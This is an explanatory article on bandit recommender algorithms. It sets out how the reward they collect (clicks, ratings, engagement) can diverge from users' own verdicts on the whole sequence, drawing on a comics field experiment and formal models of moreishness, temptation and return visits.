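# Why the reward a bandit recommender collects can disagree with users' own verdict on what they were shown

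## How a bandit recommender works and three ways to score it

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos, songs, news stories or products, to show a person. A bandit recommender learns what to choose by trial and error. It shows an item, receives a number called the reward (based on a click, minutes watched or a rating, for example), and uses the rewards so far to choose the next item. The algorithm that earns the most reward is not always the one whose users most often say it matched their tastes. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had people read and rate fifty comics each. The algorithm with the highest total averaged 324 rating points per reader, and 30 of its 39 readers (77%) said afterwards that the sequence had captured their preferences well. Another algorithm averaged 308 points, and 33 of its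 41 readers (80%) said the same. Groups of about forty are too small to show that either difference is more than chance, but nothing in the way a bandit works guarantees that the two scores will agree.

### The problem a bandit solves

The name "bandit" comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, the K-armed bandit, which has K options, called arms, and T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round the algorithm picks one arm and receives its reward, but gets no information about the rewards the other arms would have given. In a comics recommender, an arm might be a series, and picking it means showing the reader the next strip from that series. The aim is to maximize the expected cumulative reward, which is the sum of the rewards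 over all T rounds, averaged over chance.

The algorithm receives a reward only for the arm it chooses, so it has to use some rounds to try arms that look worse, in case they are actually better. This is called exploration, and playing the arm that looks best is called exploitation. Every bandit algorithm is a rule for dividing rounds between the two.

The basic model also assumes that every pull of an arm is an independent draw from the same fixed reward distribution, regardless of the round or what came before. This is fairly plausible in Slivkins's example of a news site, where each round brings a new visitor from the same population. It is a much stronger assumption when one person receives the whole sequence, because the fortieth strip of a series must then be as welcome, on average, as the first. Satiation (the fall in enjoyment after repeated exposure) would be enough to violate the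 assumption.

Researchers usually grade a bandit by its regret: the expected cumulative reward of a reference policy minus that of the algorithm. With fixed distributions the reference policy is to play the best arm every time. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(a) the average reward of arm a, the regret of one run of picks a₁ to a_T is

R(T) = μ* · T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

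and the expected regret is the average of this over many runs. The formula uses the arms' true averages, so an algorithm gets no credit for a lucky click on a bad arm.

### Four rules for choosing, on one small example

Suppose a site has two comic series. Readers click on series A with probability 0.7 and on series B with probability 0.4, and the algorithm does not know either number. There are ten rounds, and each click gives a reward of 1. Showing A every time would bring 7 clicks on average. Alternating between the series would bring 5.5, a regret of 1.5.

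We can compare algorithms fairly by fixing the outcome of each showing in advance, as Slivkins does in his proofs. Suppose the first seven showings of A would produce 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 and the first nine showings of B would produce 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. A is the better series, but it happens to start with a miss, while B starts with a click.

A purely greedy rule tries each series once, then always shows the one with the higher average. After two rounds, A's average is 0 and B's is 1. B's average can fall but never reach 0, so the rule shows B for all eight remaining rounds, with a regret of 2.7. It would keep showing B in any further rounds. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains that a greedy rule's regret generally grows in proportion to the horizon because a low first reward from the best arm can stop the rule from ever choosing it again.

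**ε-greedy** is the simplest fix. It plays the current leader with probability 1 − ε and picks an arm at random with probability ε. In the example, if ε is 0.1, A has a one-in-twenty chance of being shown in each round after the second, so there is only about a one-in-three chance that it is shown again within the ten rounds. A larger ε would find A sooner but then waste more rounds on B.

**Explore-then-commit** plays every arm a set number of times, then plays the one with the best average until the end. With one trial each, it would commit to B and do exactly as badly as the greedy rule. With three trials each, A averages 0.67 against 0.33 for B, the algorithm plays A for the last four rounds, and the regret falls to 0.9. Long exploration wastes rounds on bad arms, while short exploration leaves the averages noisy and risks committing to the wrong arm. Slivkins shows that these two sources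 of regret balance when the number of trials per arm is on the order of T^(2/3), and the regret then grows at about that rate too.

**UCB**, short for upper confidence bound, decides how much to explore from what it has seen. It plays every arm once, and then in each round t it picks the arm with the highest value of

m + √(2 ln t / n)

where m is the arm's average reward so far, n is the number of times the algorithm has played it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as an arm collects plays and creeps up while the arm sits idle. On the same ten rounds UCB behaves like this:

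| Round | Value for A | Value for B | Shown | Click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | A | 0 |
| 2 | – | – | B | 1 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 2.48 | B | 0 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.68 | B | 0 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.37 | A | 1 |
| 6 | 1.84 | 1.43 | A | 1 |
| 7 | 1.81 | 1.47 | A | 1 |
| 8 | 1.77 | 1.51 | A | 1 |
| 9 | 1.74 | 1.54 | A | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.57 | B | 0 |

After two misses on B, the algorithm returns to A in round 5. In round 10 it tries B again, although A's average is twice as high, because it has tried B only three times. The regret is 1.2. Slivkins derives the bonus for rewards between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues applied the same formula to ratings from 1 to 9, where the bonus is smaller relative to the gaps between averages, so the algorithm explores less.

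**Thompson sampling** explores at random, and explores more when it is less certain which arm is best. For each arm it keeps a probability distribution over the arm's possible click rate. In every round it draws one random value from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. For clicks, each distribution is a Beta distribution with two parameters, both usually starting at 1. A click adds 1 to the first parameter and a miss adds 1 to the second. An arm with a poor record always keeps some chance of being shown, and that chance rises when the other arm is shown and gets no click. After the opening miss on A and click on B, the algorithm would show A next with probability one in six. If it showed B and the reader did not click, that probability would rise to three in ten.

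Over many rounds, the rules differ clearly in regret. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts ε-greedy, whose regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3), with UCB, whose regret grows like √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is roughly 460 against 100 after ten thousand rounds. The rate for ε-greedy requires an ε that shrinks over time. With a constant ε, the random picks keep losing reward, and regret can grow in proportion to T. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002) that simple rules can keep regret growth logarithmic, the slowest possible, for any bounded rewards. Thompson sampling dates from 1933, but the first logarithmic bound on its regret came only in 2012, according to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012).

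Over a short horizon, such as a few dozen recommendations to one person, the ranking of bandit algorithms depends on the case. In *Adaptively Optimize Content Recommendation Using Multi Armed Bandit Algorithms in E-commerce*, Xiang, West and colleagues (2021) replayed past experiments from a large shopping site about a thousand times, and Thompson sampling earned the most reward on average. UCB did slightly better in simulated data where the better of two page versions changed partway through.

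All of these results take the reward as given. The four rules work the same way if the reward is minutes watched or ratings instead of clicks, apart from adjustments for scale. Low regret means that an algorithm came close to the most reward any algorithm could have collected, but theorems about regret don't address whether that reward was worth collecting.

### Three measurements that go by the name of satisfaction

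Writers on recommenders use "satisfaction" to mean at least three different things. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reviews several of them under a single heading. Some systems infer satisfaction from how long people watch and how often they react positively, while others infer it from questionnaire answers.

Engagement is behaviour that the platform logs as people use the service, such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares. Users usually produce it without answering any question. If the log shows that someone watched a video to the end, whoever reads it still has to infer what that person thought of the video.

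A momentary rating is a score that a user gives to one item right after consuming it, so it reflects the user's opinion of that item only. The comics study used momentary ratings on a nine-point scale as the reward. This makes the disagreement in that study harder to explain away, because the algorithms were already using readers' stated opinions rather than clicks.

Hindsight satisfaction is the share of users who say, when asked once at the end, that the whole sequence of recommendations captured their preferences well. The question is about how well the sequence fit the user's tastes, which can differ from how much they enjoyed each item. One reader might enjoy nearly every comic strip, rate them seven, and still answer no because her favourite series hardly appeared. Another might not care much for comics, rate every strip five, and answer yes because the algorithm found the series he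 minds least. Cumulative reward ranks the first reader well above the second and hindsight satisfaction reverses the order, even though neither reader has made a mistake.

An algorithm can learn from a click or a rating before its next pick. A user's verdict on the whole sequence arrives after the last round, so it could only help with later users or with the same user on another day.

### What deployed systems count

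Most deployed recommenders optimize for engagement. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), an early study on Yahoo's front page, set the pattern for bandits by defining the reward as 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, which makes an article's expected reward its click-through rate. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) still described most recommendation engines as predictors of engagement, and warned of a potentially large gap between engagement and anything a designer would want to call value. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports that aggregate engagement is the central business metric on one of China's largest short-video platforms.

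Companies also use many non-engagement signals, because ranking by likely reactions may or may not serve value, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), which draws on the experience of people who build large recommenders. But engagement signals have the advantage of being quick and plentiful. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2026) describe how designers must choose between the full reward for long-term satisfaction, which may take several weeks to arrive and so slows learning, and short-term proxies, which are available at once but reflect the long-term goal imperfectly.

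Many people upload short videos without choosing a thumbnail. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a bandit that Google uses to choose one for them. It runs after the recommender has ranked the videos, so it decides how a video looks on the homepage but not which videos appear. The arms are a handful of frames from the video. The reward is 1 if the viewer makes what the company counts as a qualified visit or keeps watching, and 0 if the viewer skips at once or ignores the video. The team chose Thompson sampling over UCB because feedback reaches the system with a delay. UCB would show every viewer the same frame until new feedback arrived, while Thompson sampling's random draws keep the choice varied.

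The bandit raised "satisfied CTR" (CTR is click-through rate) by 1.72% and "satisfied engagement" by 3.23% over the old default, a frame from the middle of the video. Picking among the candidate frames at random did worse than the default, so the gain came from learning rather than variety. Han and colleagues describe the two metrics as proprietary composites that reflect long watch time and positive interactions such as likes and saves, so every component they name is a form of engagement.

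## The comics experiment that set reward against hindsight

Google's thumbnail bandit learns from what viewers do, while the algorithms in the comics experiment learned from what readers said about each comic. At the end, Liu and colleagues also asked the readers about the sequence as a whole, so the same people supplied both the reward and the overall verdict.

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether people's preferences stay the same while a bandit makes recommendations to them. To do this, they built a web platform on which any bandit algorithm can choose items for paid participants. They compared algorithms on the two scores to show what else the platform could do. They describe this part of the paper as exploratory and warn more than once against treating it as definitive.

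### Fifty strips and a rating after each

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They had to live in the United States and have completed at least 500 earlier tasks, with an approval rate above 97%. Liu and colleagues picked comics because a strip takes little time to read and few people already have strong views about comics, whereas many do about music.

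The five arms were comic series from the website GoComics: *Lisa Benson* (conservative political cartoons), *Nick Anderson* (liberal political cartoons), *Baldo* (family), *The Born Loser* (office) and *The Argyle Sweater* (gags). The researchers took the 60 most-liked strips of 2018 from each series and shuffled them once. Every reader saw the strips of a series in that same order, so any two readers who had seen three strips of *Baldo* had seen the same three.

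Each participant filled in a short background survey and then read 50 comic strips. After each strip, they rated their enjoyment on a slider from 1 to 9, and this rating was the reward. The slider stayed transparent until they clicked on it, so that no starting value could bias the rating. The platform accepted no response in the first ten seconds. It also asked a factual question about the strip, such as how many characters it had. The session took less than half an hour and paid $7.50 to those who answered at least 70% of these attention checks correctly. Of the 360 people who finished, 316 passed, and the results cover only them.

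The platform randomly assigned each participant to one of seven conditions, without telling them which. The chance was one in four for the Self-selected condition, where readers picked the series for the next strip themselves, and one in eight for each of the other six. Four of those six were bandits: UCB, Thompson sampling, explore-then-commit, and ε-greedy with ε fixed at 0.1. For each new reader, the bandit started with no data and learned only from that reader's ratings. Liu and colleagues point out that a commercial recommender would usually also draw on other users' histories.

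The last two conditions ignored the ratings. CYCLE went through the five series in turn ten times, while REPEAT showed ten strips from each series before moving to the next. Both contained the same fifty strips, which let the researchers test whether order alone changes how much people enjoy them.

If the attention checks had removed people evenly, the assignment odds would have left about 79 readers in the Self-selected group and 40 in each of the others. The Self-selected group had 74 and the others had between 38 and 44 each, so no condition seems to have lost many more people than the rest.

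After the last strip, readers took a survey that tested their memory of some strips and asked whether they would rather choose comics for themselves. It also included the question used for the hindsight satisfaction score: "Do you feel that the sequence of recommendations captured your preferences well?" The Self-selected readers had received no recommendations, so Liu and colleagues interpret the question as being about the comics these readers had picked. That makes it a rather different question, close to asking people whether their own choices suited them.

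### Reward and hindsight in the seven groups

The table lists the conditions by cumulative reward, averaged over the readers in each group, with each condition's rank on both scores.

| Condition | Readers | Cumulative reward | Rank | Hindsight satisfaction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | 39 | 324.49 | 1 | 76.92% | 4 |
| UCB | 40 | 323.70 | 2 | 75.00% | 5 |
| Self-selected | 74 | 319.36 | 3 | 81.08% | 1 |
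| CYCLE | 40 | 316.50 | 4 | 77.50% | 3 |
| Thompson sampling | 44 | 312.37 | 5 | 72.73% | 6 |
| ε-greedy | 41 | 307.59 | 6 | 80.49% | 2 |
| REPEAT | 38 | 301.63 | 7 | 63.16% | 7 |

A reader's total could range from 50, if they rated every strip 1, to 450, if they rated every strip 9. The groups' averages were close, at 6.49 per strip for explore-then-commit and 6.03 for REPEAT, a difference of less than half a point on a nine-point scale.

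Individual readers differed far more than the groups did. Liu and colleagues print a range beside each average, such as 209 to 440 for explore-then-commit, and label these ranges 95% confidence intervals. The ranges are too wide to be confidence intervals for the group averages. With 39 readers, an interval that wide would require individual totals to have a standard deviation of nearly 370, but the standard deviation of totals between 50 and 450 can be at most about 200. The ranges make sense as the spread of individual totals, with most readers between about 4 and 9 per strip. A few unusually generous or harsh raters in a group of forty could therefore move its average by several points.

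Spearman's rank correlation gives a single number for how far the two orders differ. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a condition's two ranks and n is the number of conditions, then

ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of d²) / (n · (n² − 1))

The squared differences in the table add up to 40, and n is 7, so ρ = 1 − 240/336, or about 0.29. This weak positive correlation depends entirely on REPEAT, which ranks last on both scores. The correlation over the other six conditions is −0.14.

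Counting pairs supports the same conclusion. The seven conditions make 21 pairs, and reward and hindsight agree on which condition did better in 13 of them. Six of those 13 pairs include REPEAT, the sequence readers clearly liked least, which did worst on both scores. In the 15 pairs without REPEAT, the scores agree seven times and disagree eight times, about what coin tosses would produce. Among the other six conditions, then, knowing which of two collected more reward did not help predict which one its readers would endorse.

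Explore-then-commit, UCB and Thompson sampling rank in the same order on reward and hindsight satisfaction. The two rankings of the four bandits disagree only because of ε-greedy, which had the lowest reward and the highest hindsight satisfaction. If two of the 33 ε-greedy readers who endorsed their sequence had answered differently, explore-then-commit would have ranked first on both scores.

Liu and colleagues also illustrate the gap by comparing UCB with the Self-selected group. UCB collected about four points more reward than the Self-selected readers gave their own picks, but those readers were more likely to endorse what they had read (81% to 75%). Based on this, Liu and colleagues suggest that people care about aspects of the experience besides cumulative reward, and that researchers should judge bandits by a broader set of measures. The suggestion is sensible, but this comparison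 is poor evidence for it on its own, because the groups differed in who chose the comics as well as in which comics they read.

I find the CYCLE row more telling than either pair, because CYCLE made no attempt to learn anything about the reader.

Even so, 31 of CYCLE's 40 readers said the sequence had captured their preferences well, a higher share than for three of the four bandits. CYCLE also collected more reward than Thompson sampling and ε-greedy. Its readers could not have known that their ratings had no effect on the sequence. Their answers may reflect how much they liked the mix of comics, or how pleasant the half-hour was, at least as much as how well anything had learned their tastes.

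### How differently the four bandits behaved

Judging by the formulas in the paper's appendix, three of the four bandits seem to have spent most of their time doing nearly the same thing, although the four names suggest distinct ways of exploring.

Explore-then-commit explored for only six rounds, because Liu and colleagues set the length at half of T^(2/3), rounded down, with T = 50. In those rounds, each series got one strip, and one series got a second. According to the paper's main text, the algorithm then showed only the series with the best average from those six rounds. The formula in the appendix instead recalculates the averages in every round from all the ratings so far. Under that formula, the algorithm never commits to a series. After the first six rounds it follows the greedy rule, moving to another series whenever the leader's average drops below the runner-up's. Liu's doctoral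 thesis, *Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2023), reprints the experiment and gives the same formula.

On that reading, explore-then-commit is almost the same as ε-greedy, minus the random pick in about one round out of ten.

UCB was close to greedy for another reason, which is that its bonus was not scaled to the range of the ratings. Ratings from 1 to 9 cover a range eight times as wide as rewards between 0 and 1, so the bonus would have to be eight times as large for the usual guarantee to hold. For a series shown only once, the bonus that Liu and colleagues used reaches only 2.8 rating points by round 50. If the first strip of a series scored three points below the leader's average, the bonus alone could not make UCB show that series again during the session.

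For an imaginary reader who always rates the five series 7, 6, 6, 5 and 4, the formulas would give the following results, with the ε-greedy results averaged over its random picks.

| Rule | Strips from the favourite series | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | 45 or 46 | 340 to 343 |
| ε-greedy | about 42 | about 337 |
| UCB, bonus as used | 39 | 335 |
| UCB, bonus eight times as large | about 14 | about 294 |
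| CYCLE | 10 | 280 |

The three bandits finish within about eight points of one another, all far ahead of CYCLE. With a larger bonus, UCB would have finished closer to CYCLE than to the other bandits, because fifty rounds would have been too few for it to finish exploring.

The results with real readers were very different. Explore-then-commit and UCB beat CYCLE by only seven or eight points, and ε-greedy fell nine points short of it. Perhaps most readers had no clear favourite, or enjoyed their favourite less as the strips went on. The algorithms may also have settled on the wrong series. Their first estimate of each series came from a single strip, which was the same for every reader because the order of strips was fixed. A weak opening strip could have put a good series at a disadvantage in all three groups.

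Thompson sampling was the exception, and it explored much more than the textbook version does. For each series, the algorithm kept a probability distribution over the nine possible ratings, starting as if the series had already received each rating once. In every round it simulated one rating for each series and showed the series with the highest. The textbook version would simulate an average rating for each series instead, and those averages vary less as ratings come in, whereas a single simulated rating always varies as much as the reader's ratings do. After ten strips of a series, all rated 7, the simulated rating would still fall below 7 about a third of the time. This extra exploration may be why Thompson sampling earned slightly less than CYCLE.

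These details weaken the most striking contrast in the results, between explore-then-commit and ε-greedy. After its opening rounds, ε-greedy picked at random about 4.5 times per reader, and one in five of those picks would have landed on the leader anyway. The two algorithms would therefore have made different choices on only three or four strips out of fifty, ignoring any later effects on the averages. To explain the 17-point difference in reward, each of those strips would have had to lower the total by almost five rating points. Chance differences between the readers in each group are a more likely source of much of the gap.

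If the algorithm committed after six rounds, as described in the main text, the two rules differed more. But ε-greedy then collected less reward when we would expect it to collect more, since it could still switch away from a series that a reader had stopped enjoying.

### Two self-reports and a missing step

The reward was readers' reported enjoyment of each strip, not clicks or time spent, so any gap between reward and hindsight satisfaction is a difference between what the same people said about individual strips and what they said about the whole sequence. Clicks and time would have meant little here, since readers had to spend at least ten seconds on every strip and finish all fifty to be paid.

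When a system learns from engagement, a user's behaviour can misrepresent what they thought of a single item. Even if the system gets every one of these opinions right, they may not add up to the user's opinion of the whole session. The comics experiment concerns only this second problem.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* concludes from its review of earlier work that questionnaire answers represent satisfaction more accurately than behaviour does. That may well be true, but a designer still has to decide whether to ask users about single items or about the whole sequence.

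The two kinds of error could also partly offset each other. People's behaviour could track their final verdict better than their ratings do, for instance if they rate a service's individual items harshly but keep returning because it suits them. The experiment cannot test this, because its paid readers could not skip a strip or come back the next day.

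## First view: the reward counts behaviour, not value

Most recommenders in use learn from behaviour, and people often do things they later regret. On this view, the algorithm is good at collecting reward, but the reward measures engagement, which is only a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for utility. In the formal models, utility means the value a user gets from an item, whether or not their behaviour shows it.

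In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that a platform can make its users worse off even if it only wants to make them happy. They compare the platform to a party host who finds an empty bowl of potato chips. Refilling it might please the guests, or it might make it harder for them to stop eating something they wish they had left alone. Refilling a bowl of salad would be fine, but the host sees an empty bowl in both cases.

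### Two selves in one session

The model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it.

The user goes through a stream of items one at a time. While System 2 is interested, each item gives it an average value of v̄. Each item also takes time, worth W, that the user could have spent on something else. After each item, System 2 stays interested with probability q. Otherwise, further items are worth nothing to it.

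With probability p, an item appeals to System 1, and the user moves on to the next item before System 2 can decide whether to stop. System 2 can end the session only after an item that doesn't appeal to System 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, from "moreish", a word for food that makes people want to keep eating.

A session therefore has two parts. In the first, the user goes through the 1/(1 − q) items that System 2 wants on average, and gains v̄ − W from each. In the second, System 1 keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts together gives

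expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It accounts for the chance that System 1 will take over, and does not open the app if the expected utility is negative.

Suppose W is 1, v̄ is 2 and q is 0.8. The user wants five items and gains 1 from each. The platform then switches to increasingly moreish content that is otherwise the same.

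| Moreishness (p) | Items wanted | Items consumed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 5 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Every step would look like an improvement to a platform that judged by session length, until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and point out that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. They prove that when the platform can vary only moreishness, the content with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

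The platform could also have lengthened sessions by improving the content. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, sessions also grow to an average of ten items, but the user's utility is 10 instead of 0.

The full distribution of session lengths doesn't necessarily help either. Both parts of a session follow the same kind of probability distribution, so swapping p and q changes nothing the platform can observe within sessions. If v̄ is 4, content with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 produces six-item sessions worth 14 to the user. Swapping the two numbers produces sessions that look the same but are worth only 2.

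### When engagement is a fair guide

Moreishness isn't always bad for users, because content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v̄ rises with moreishness, from 2 when p is 0 to 2.4 when p is 0.5, and continues at that rate. Utility then climbs from 5 to 6 as sessions grow from five items to six, but falls as they grow longer, reaching zero at nearly fourteen items. A platform that stopped at six items would leave its users better off, but it couldn't identify that stopping point from session lengths.

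Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for users than the best content available, it must be more moreish, hold System 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. The second can happen even to someone with no impulses. A person who wants to fix a tap might have to sit through five videos worth 1.5 each, for a total utility of 2.5 after subtracting 1 per video for the time spent. Two videos worth 3 each would have given a utility of 4 with less engagement.

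The same paper shows that engagement is safe to maximize when none of a service's content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, suppose that p never exceeds 0.05, v̄ always lies within 0.05 of 2, and the best session for the user has five items. Maximizing engagement would then lower the user's utility by at most about 0.6, from about 5.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) is more critical, claiming that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially in high-volume settings. In the model, this would mean that p is usually high. This is an empirical claim that could be true of short videos but false of recipes.

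A platform could find out by asking users how many items they meant to look at. If they say five and the log shows ten, the extra five imply a p of 0.83. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimizing this excess, since people who never visit have no unwanted time. They also suggest asking users after each session how satisfied they were and comparing the answers with session length. If longer sessions leave people less satisfied, the content is probably closer to chips than to salad.

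The model makes the strong simplifying assumptions that every item is an independent draw from the same distribution, that users can accurately predict how much a visit will be worth to them, and that they take the content as given. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends the idea to users who instead hold back engagement to steer the algorithm.

### Engagement levels off before value does

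Engagement can mislead a platform even when every user chooses perfectly well. This is easy to see in the multinomial logit, a standard economic model of how people choose between a few options. Each item has an attractiveness, which is a positive number, and ignoring everything on offer has an attractiveness of 1. How much a person wants each option also varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and they take whichever they want most at the time. If the attractiveness of the items on offer adds up to S, then

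chance of engagement = S/(1 + S)

expected utility = ln(1 + S)

where utility is measured against having nothing on offer. The chance of engagement can never go above 1, while utility has no ceiling. When S goes from 3 to 12, the chance of engagement rises from 0.75 to 0.92, but utility nearly doubles, from 1.39 to 2.56. A click tells the platform that an item was good enough to pick, and very little about how good it was.

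The choice of measure doesn't affect what the platform should show a single user whose tastes it knows, because both measures go up with S. The choice can matter when the platform doesn't know the user's tastes. Suppose it can show two items at a time. A popular pair has an S of 3 for everyone. A niche pair has an S of 12 for the half of users who are fans and 0.8 for the rest.

| Pair | Engagement: fans | Engagement: others | Engagement: average | Utility: fans | Utility: others | Utility: average |
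|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Niche | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 2.56 | 0.59 | 1.58 |

The popular pair gets more engagement, while the niche pair gives users more utility. The niche pair is worth far more to its fans, but most of them would have clicked on something in the popular pair anyway, so their gain hardly shows up in the click data. This happens even though users have no impulsive self and pick nothing they regret.

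The platform can do better by starting with one popular and one niche item. If the two items in each pair are equally attractive, this mix gives an average engagement of 0.77 and an average utility of 1.60, both higher than either pair gives. It also helps the platform learn which users are fans, because a user who picks the niche item has an 84% chance of being one, compared with 25% for a user who doesn't.

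After a user picks the niche item, the platform could next show another mixed pair or a full niche pair. Both have almost exactly the same chance of engagement, about 0.845, but the niche pair has an expected utility of 2.24, against 1.96 for the mixed pair. A platform that optimises only for engagement has no reason to choose the niche pair, even though the user would probably value it much more.

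Once the platform has learned everyone's tastes, it can show fans the niche pair and everyone else the popular one. Engagement then averages 0.84 and utility 1.98, both the highest these items allow. So over many visits, engagement and utility need not conflict much, provided the platform explores early. It can also raise utility without measuring it, by starting with variety and then giving weight to strong minority tastes.

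### Temptation and the pull of everything else

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) models which item people choose rather than how long they stay. In the model, each item has some enrichment for a given user, which is the value the user actually gets from it, and some temptation, which is its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two. When they rate an item afterwards, they give enrichment more weight, because rating usually involves more reflection than choosing.

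The model also includes an outside option, which is whatever the user could be doing elsewhere. One of the three authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where they had little else to do.

Here is an example in which enrichment has a weight of 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
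|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 1 | 2.75 | 6.25 |
| Popular science video | 5 | 6 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.50 | 3.50 |
| Scrolling elsewhere | 1 | 6 | 4.75 | 2.25 |

A recommender that learns from ratings would suggest the documentary. The user would ignore it, scroll elsewhere and get an enrichment of 1. A recommender that learns from clicks would suggest the cat video, and the user would get 2. The best suggestion is the popular science video, which is tempting enough to beat scrolling and gives the user 5. Adding the cat video next to it would harm the user, who would pick the cat video instead. In a model without temptation, an extra option can't hurt, since people can ignore it.

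Anwar and colleagues prove that if the platform knows everything except which outside option is currently available, its best policy is to recommend whichever item gives the highest expected enrichment in the current round. That expectation includes what the user will do if they turn the item down. For a student who should be revising for an exam, the best recommendation may be a dull item or no item at all.

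In simulations with 1,000 artificial users and 250 items, the policy beat four alternatives, including recommenders based on clicks and on ratings. Clicks worked better than ratings when the outside options were less enriching than the platform's own items, as in the example above. This complicates the first view, because a worse measure of value can still lead to better outcomes if it keeps people away from less enriching options.

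The second test used MovieLens, a large collection of film ratings that doesn't record which films people were offered but turned down. Anwar and colleagues simulated that part using the times of the ratings. They assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone, fitted their model to the data, and then treated the fitted values as the truth when comparing the algorithms. The policy won again. Both tests show that the policy works when users behave as the model assumes, but they didn't check whether real people do, and no real person received a recommendation from the policy.

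### Judging value by whether people come back

Anwar and colleagues need ratings to separate enrichment from temptation. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to do something similar in *System-2 Recommenders*, using only when people return to a service and what they looked at on earlier visits. They assume that a visit can bring someone back for two reasons. The impulsive pull of moreish content is strong at first but fades quickly, while the pull of useful content fades slowly.

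They model this with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events (seismologists use the same idea for aftershocks). The rate at which a user returns is

μ + the sum, over all past visits, of α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

where μ is a base rate and s is the time since the visit. The first term in the sum is the impulsive pull, with α₁ depending on how moreish the content was for that user. The second is the pull of value, with α₂ depending on its utility. The two β's set how quickly each pull fades, and the model requires β₁ to be larger than β₂.

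In most of Agarwal and colleagues' simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. Right after a visit that was equally moreish and useful, the impulsive pull is four times as strong as the pull of value, but one unit of time later the pull of value is five times as strong as the impulsive one. With enough visits, an algorithm can use this difference in timing to work out which kinds of content the user values, and they prove that under certain conditions only one set of parameters fits the data. One condition is that what a user sees on a visit can't depend on when their earlier visits happened. A bandit that updates after every visit seems to break this condition.

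Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data generated from the model itself. Recommending by estimated utility reached the highest utility possible in the simulation, while maximizing engagement reached only around half of that once moreishness and utility were even slightly opposed. When the pulls of moreishness and utility faded at the same speed, the method could not tell them apart. The test that varied the fading speeds used about a million visits by a single simulated user. No real person makes that many visits, so a platform would have to pool data from users who seem similar, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest.

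Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their model in the real world, and that people may keep returning to a service that doesn't serve their long-term goals. They leave long-term addiction out of the model, and they warn that a service can meet even a target like daily active users by leaving people wanting more, so that they keep coming back. I'd therefore be cautious about treating return visits as a clean measure of value, though they are probably a better measure than time spent in a single session.

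### The reply from revealed preference

Economists have traditionally answered that choices are the best evidence of what people want, an idea called revealed preference. A user gives up time to watch a video but gives up nothing by saying they would rather watch documentaries. Users also know things about their lives that no designer does. Someone who watches cat videos after a long shift may be getting what they need, and a designer who decides otherwise is substituting their own taste for the user's. Surveys also produce orders of magnitude less data than behaviour does, according to Kleinberg and colleagues.

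Some evidence suggests that personalization also makes people better off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated that personalized rankings gave consumers substantially more surplus than a single bestseller list, although some gained much more than others. Consumer surplus is the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. Economists usually estimate it from choices, so in a result like this they tend to assume, rather than test, that choices reveal what people want.

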